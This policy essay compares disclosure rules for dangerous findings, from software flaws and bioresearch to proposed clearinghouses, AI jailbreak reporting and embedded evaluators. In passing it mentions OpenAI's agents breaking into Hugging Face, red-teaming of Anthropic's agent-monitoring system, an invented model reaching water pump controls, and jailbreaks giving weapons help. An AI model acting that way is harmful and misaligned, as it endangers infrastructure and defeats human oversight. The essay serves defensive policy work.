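Directive 203 and the Butler Review's advice cover how officials should word a finding, not who should release it or when. Software security has had customs for releasing findings since the late 1980s, and several groups want to adapt them to AI. Any such rules must specify who decides on release, how quickly, what the public learns in the meantime, and what happens if part of the finding leaks.

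### Software flaws

People who found a flaw in a program once had no agreed way to report it. Some published it immediately, and some companies denied the flaw or treated the finder as an attacker. In an essay for Aspen Digital, four employees of the cable company Comcast describe how coordinated disclosure grew out of these disputes. Under this practice, the finder first tells those who can fix the problem, and the public is told later, on an agreed timetable.

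The finder first reports the flaw privately to the software's maker. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many companies, the finder can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which Carnegie Mellon University set up in 1988. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix. The public then gets a description of the flaw, usually with the fix.

A deadline stops the software maker from suppressing the report. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days so users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team allows only seven days.

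Until then the public usually hears nothing. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing, within a week of each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires. Customers then know to expect a fix, and attackers learn very little.

Secrets of this kind sometimes get out early. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel and other chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most modern processors. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But programmers were changing the public code of the Linux operating system, outsiders guessed why, and the technology site The Register ran a partial account on 2 January. The companies published the next day. CERT/CC, which nobody had warned, first advised people to replace their processors, then changed its advice to installing updates.

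### When the government finds the flaw

A government may not want a flaw fixed, because its spies can use it. The United States decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, published in November 2017, makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

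An agency that discovers a flaw submits it with a recommendation. Other agencies with a stake have five business days to state their position, according to a law firm's summary, *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. A review board then ratifies the agencies' agreement or takes a vote. Dark Reading reported that the board has members from ten agencies, including the CIA and the Treasury, and meets monthly. If the board chooses disclosure, the maker of the flawed product is told within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). Gizmodo noted that the agencies can act much faster if attacks are under way.

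The board includes no private companies. An analyst quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) welcomed the charter's list of participants but objected that "this is policy not law", so any administration could change it. A group of senators had already proposed a law. In a statement that Lawfare reproduced, the White House argued that publishing the charter would build confidence in the process.

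The charter also called for an annual public report, but the first figures came out only in early 2025. They showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years. They did not show how many it had kept secret, so nobody outside the government can tell whether disclosure is the default in practice.

The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's publication to the government's loss of hacking tools that others then used in large attacks. One NSA tool exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in March 2017, a month before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the tool to disrupt British hospitals and many other organisations that had not installed the fix. The NSA had failed to keep the tool secret, and many users had too little time to protect themselves.

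### The flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have a harder problem, because nobody can issue a quick fix for a virus. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a flu conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had obtained a similar result with a hybrid virus. Fouchier's paper was under review at the journal Science, and Kawaoka's at Nature.

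The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice, and in December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding, but both journals held the papers back while they considered it. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

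Meanwhile, the public debate rested on Fouchier's talk and interviews, which left many people believing that he had made an airborne virus that was deadly to ferrets. But the ferrets that caught it through the air had survived. Ferrets died when the researchers put a large dose directly into their windpipes. Fouchier explained this publicly at the end of February, five months after the talk.

That month, experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Countries with outbreaks needed to know which mutations to watch for, and nobody had found a workable way to give the details only to them. In March the American board read revised manuscripts, heard new evidence and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May. Science published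 Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence.

Hundreds of people had heard the talk before the board saw the papers, so the review came too late to shape their first impression of the findings. In the same week as the reversal, the US government adopted a policy requiring agencies to look for such dangers in research they were funding, well before anyone submitted a paper. No known attack has used the published details, but biological attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence that publishing was safe.

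### A clearinghouse for dangerous AI abilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and adapted the software model to findings about what an AI system can do. At the time, an executive order required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. A shorter version of the proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, said the office receiving the results had been neither assigned nor funded to coordinate a response. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

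Under the proposal, anyone who finds a dangerous ability would report it to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The finder might be the developer, an outside evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. The coordinator would assess the type and urgency of the danger, then pass the report to a working group that can act on it. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would lead on cyberattacks, and the health department on biological weapons. The coordinator would keep cases that fit no existing agency, such as a model that can copy itself and act without human control. A threat of hundreds of deaths would go to the president and the National Security Council.

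A report would describe the dangerous-capability tests and their results in full, so officials could ask about the other 19 tests. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because a thief could use them to build a rival. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests could supply much of the format. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

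Heron, the invented model that reached a small water company's pump controls in 4 of 20 runs, might pass through the system like this:

| When | What happens | Who now knows |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The government laboratory reports every result, including the failures at the hospital and the bank, along with the test conditions | The developer and the coordinator |
| Day 3 | The coordinator classes the finding as a cyber threat that needs attention but is not an emergency | The working group led by CISA |
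| Week 2 | CISA repeats the test without the network map, and Heron succeeds once in 20 runs. The developer tightens Heron's safeguards | The same people |
| Week 6 | CISA tells water companies which weakness to fix, but not how the testers instructed Heron | Several thousand engineers and managers |
| No set date | Somebody publishes the finding, or nobody does | Perhaps the public |

The times are invented because the proposal leaves them open. O'Brien and colleagues want deadlines for developers' reports and point to existing American rules, such as the 72-hour limit for reporting serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but they do not set a date for telling the public. In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee summarize the aim as giving defenders as much time as possible before information about a capability is "disclosed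 or leaked". Software disclosure has the same aim, but its deadline also guarantees that users eventually find out.

CISA would learn the test conditions that were left out by the time the Heron finding reached a headline, which is an advantage over a chain of briefings. But by week 6 thousands of people would know part of the finding. If one of them told a reporter that Heron could attack a water company, the coordinator would have the full record and could correct the story, but the proposal doesn't require the coordinator to do so.

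The head start may also be shorter than the proposal assumes. In one of its examples, a company discovers that its unreleased model is much better at hacking, and the government uses the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. An adversary matches the model a year later and achieves almost nothing. Anthropic's Project Glasswing later did something similar without a government coordinator. But the British institute's 2026 estimate is that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in hacking ability in about six months, so infrastructure operators such as water companies would have to fix their systems much faster.

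Many experts thought existing definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. Companies afraid of punishment might then report everything and overwhelm the office, or report too little because they were unsure the law would protect them. Several experts also worried about small improvements that add up to a large danger, though none seems worth reporting on its own. A system designed to catch only sudden jumps would miss these improvements.

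### Would a clearinghouse be a new place to leak from?

A single office that held every company's most alarming results would attract spies, and its staff could leak them to reporters. AI companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they feared leaks from bodies with weaker security than their own. Their paper mainly proposes that officials collect less information, without asking how a company achieved a capability. Officials would also share only what each recipient needed and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Under the paper's proposed voluntary agreements, an agency that let information leak would have to notify the coordinator immediately.

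Collecting fewer details helps keep methods secret, but it does less to hide the fact that a capability exists. A one-line report that a model can design a new virus could still be an idea hazard. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that without a trusted office to report to, frustrated finders may go public too early and alert attackers. That argument is reasonable for independent researchers, who have few other options, but weaker for large developers, which can already call the government.

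The United States now has a clearinghouse, but it handles software flaws. The June 2026 order that gave the NSA its role in testing also required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse within 30 days (Federal Register). The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, promising to receive and fix flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. An official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said it would stop organisations from scanning for and fixing the same flaws twice. The White House would not name the companies taking part.

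Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. When Gold Eagle launched, the government had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August, CISA introduced software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Suitable reports then go into the agency's existing coordinated disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

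Banks have already raised concerns about leaks. The Treasury had promised to keep the results of scans of their systems private and away from regulators, but Gold Eagle exists to share findings across the government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, warned in American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* about disclosing flaws "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data". A 2015 law protects companies that share such information, but K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) pointed out that the law's main protections were authorised only until 30 September. A senior official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

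There is little evidence of results. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports and prioritizing fixes, according to CyberScoop. A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that some experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to fix first.

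Gold Eagle also does not address most of the problem that O'Brien and colleagues raise. If Mythos finds a flaw in a bank's software, the flaw can be reported to Gold Eagle. But the finding that Mythos could get into classified systems within hours, if correct, is about the model's ability. The order handles that through a separate, secret testing framework.

### Reports of flaws in AI systems

An AI system can also have flaws, such as a safeguard that fails to stop it from giving dangerous help. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 paper by 34 authors on how outsiders should report such flaws. A flaw in one model often exists in rival models, but researchers may report it to only one company or not at all.

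One proposal is a standard form that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. If the flaw is harmful output, the form should also say how often it occurs, because a failure in half of all conversations calls for a different response than a failure in one in a million. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the form to every affected company and to suitable government agencies. The center would also set a delay before the public is told, and could extend it if a company needed more time. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules.

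In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make a similar proposal for safeguard failures. They mainly object to confidentiality agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who find ways to get a model to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the researchers need permission to discuss their findings, even after a fix. The companies also grade the findings themselves, using unpublished criteria, and have a reason to grade them leniently.

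Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the exact method and the harmful output confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports on a common scale and tell all affected companies and relevant officials at the same time. It would also publish statistics, including how long each model's developer took to fix problems.

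The proposal might have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery about Fable 5 was. An outside grade would have given both sides and the public a more reliable assessment than Anthropic's own. After the restrictions, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale for such bypasses in cybersecurity.

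Google has argued that disclosure programmes are unsuited to these failures because fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. Both may be right about different failures. A fixed deadline works poorly when a repair takes a year, though publishing only a general description would limit the damage. Fixed deadlines also work poorly for open-weight models, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

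The risk of a leak is greater here than with O'Brien and colleagues' clearinghouse, because a useful flaw report must explain how to reproduce the failure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose identity checks and narrower confidentiality agreements. They can also point to CERT/CC as a precedent, since it has handled dangerous details for decades. Gleave runs a nonprofit that tests models for AI companies and could benefit from more formal testing, but both have first-hand experience of the current system. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a serious failure involving chemical weapons and received only an automatic reply.

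Companies have adopted parts of these ideas. Anthropic accepts reports about Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards from anyone, without payment or a confidentiality agreement, and lets researchers publish once they and the company agree on the timing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business exclude failures of such safeguards from their disclosure programmes. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though it will achieve little unless AI developers respond to the reports.

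### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can report only what they can find without inside access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as its own risk assessors have. The evaluators would normally work in the company's offices and, if possible, stay permanently.

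The paper describes several levels of disclosure. At the lowest, nobody outside learns that an assessment took place. The next level reveals who assessed which company, when and for what purpose. A summary report adds the main findings, the evaluators' recommendations and the limits on their access. A detailed report also gives the evidence and reasoning, so readers can judge the conclusions for themselves. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months.

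They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company stop the findings from being published but not hide the fact that the assessment took place. The clause might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it might protect them less than they hope, because readers who knew a company had used it would suspect bad news. Charnock and colleagues prefer to let the company correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluators would control everything else and disclose whether the removals affect their conclusions.

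The effect of a rule on redactions depends largely on how narrowly it defines what companies may remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies should not be able to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But his list of permitted removals includes commercially sensitive information, which could cover much of what Anthropic later redacted from METR's assessment of the company's research speed.

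Inspectors work permanently at American nuclear plants and inside the largest banks, but the two industries have different disclosure rules. The nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports. Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, partly because a bad report could start a run on a sound bank. AI findings resemble both, since people at risk want to know about a danger but a detailed report might help someone cause it.

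If a problem was too urgent to wait three months, the evaluators would first tell a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board if the problem was serious or the company did too little. In exceptional cases, they could send a nearly complete report to a government body. The paper proposes this only once such arrangements are established, because the prospect might discourage companies from volunteering.

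Two trials have taken place. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one within a day. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two, but could not question the model involved. They relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work.

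Both companies' chief executives have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei has promised ongoing access. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support. The trials show that outsiders can find real problems this way, but two short visits can't show whether evaluators who stay for years remain independent. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff and making evaluators wait before joining a company they have assessed.

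### How much should outside evaluators be told?

Most evaluators still work from outside, and some learn almost nothing about the model except its answers. In a separate paper from January 2026, Charnock and colleagues sorted evaluators' access to models into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do and learn | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask the model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about it | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
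| AL2 | See some of the model's internal workings, with substantial information | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
| AL3 | Examine and retrain the model freely, with comprehensive information | A leap in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

The information could include the company's own test results, details of its safeguards and facts about the training data. Knowing the test results helps evaluators look where the company did not. The paper connects the three levels to phrases in the EU's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it. The code doesn't use the levels, so in practice the company still decides what access is appropriate.

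Giving evaluators more access increases what they could leak. An evaluator who can retrain a model learns how to get around its safeguards, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. The paper suggests temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator opens, and reading rooms that documents can't leave.

The levels could make a short public statement more informative, although they do not determine what the public is told. "Independent experts found no dangerous ability" means much less after four days at AL1 than after a month at AL3. A company could publish the level and the number of days without helping an attacker.

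### If part of a finding leaks anyway

The rules differ most over deadlines and over what they offer once secrecy has failed.

| Rules | Who decides what to release | When the public hears | Provision for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software disclosure | The finder or CERT/CC | Usually after 45 to 90 days | Publish early |
| Equities process | A board of government agencies | After the maker's fix, or never | Tell the maker, if there is still time |
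| Clearinghouse for AI abilities | Mainly the coordinator | No set date | Share little, and report any breach to the coordinator |
| AI flaw reports | A coordination centre | After a delay that the centre sets | Check identities, and keep methods confidential |
| Embedded assessments | The evaluators, within the company's redaction rights | At least every three months | Limit what evaluators can take away |

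The Comcast employees also propose publishing the criteria for who gets early access to a powerful hacking model and the rules for using it, while keeping technical details secret. Comcast might well qualify, so it has an interest in clear criteria, but so do the companies that would be left out. An article in War on the Rocks counted several more plans for sharing information about AI risks between government and industry, and concluded that it was time to build something.

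The AI proposals mostly cover how to prevent leaks, with much less on how to respond to one. Publishing early worked fairly well for Meltdown because most of the fixes were nearly ready, but it would be reckless for a biological finding with no remedy. Even then, the people holding the finding can often correct a false impression without revealing the dangerous part. For example, Fouchier did not have to reveal any mutations to explain that the ferrets infected through the air had survived.
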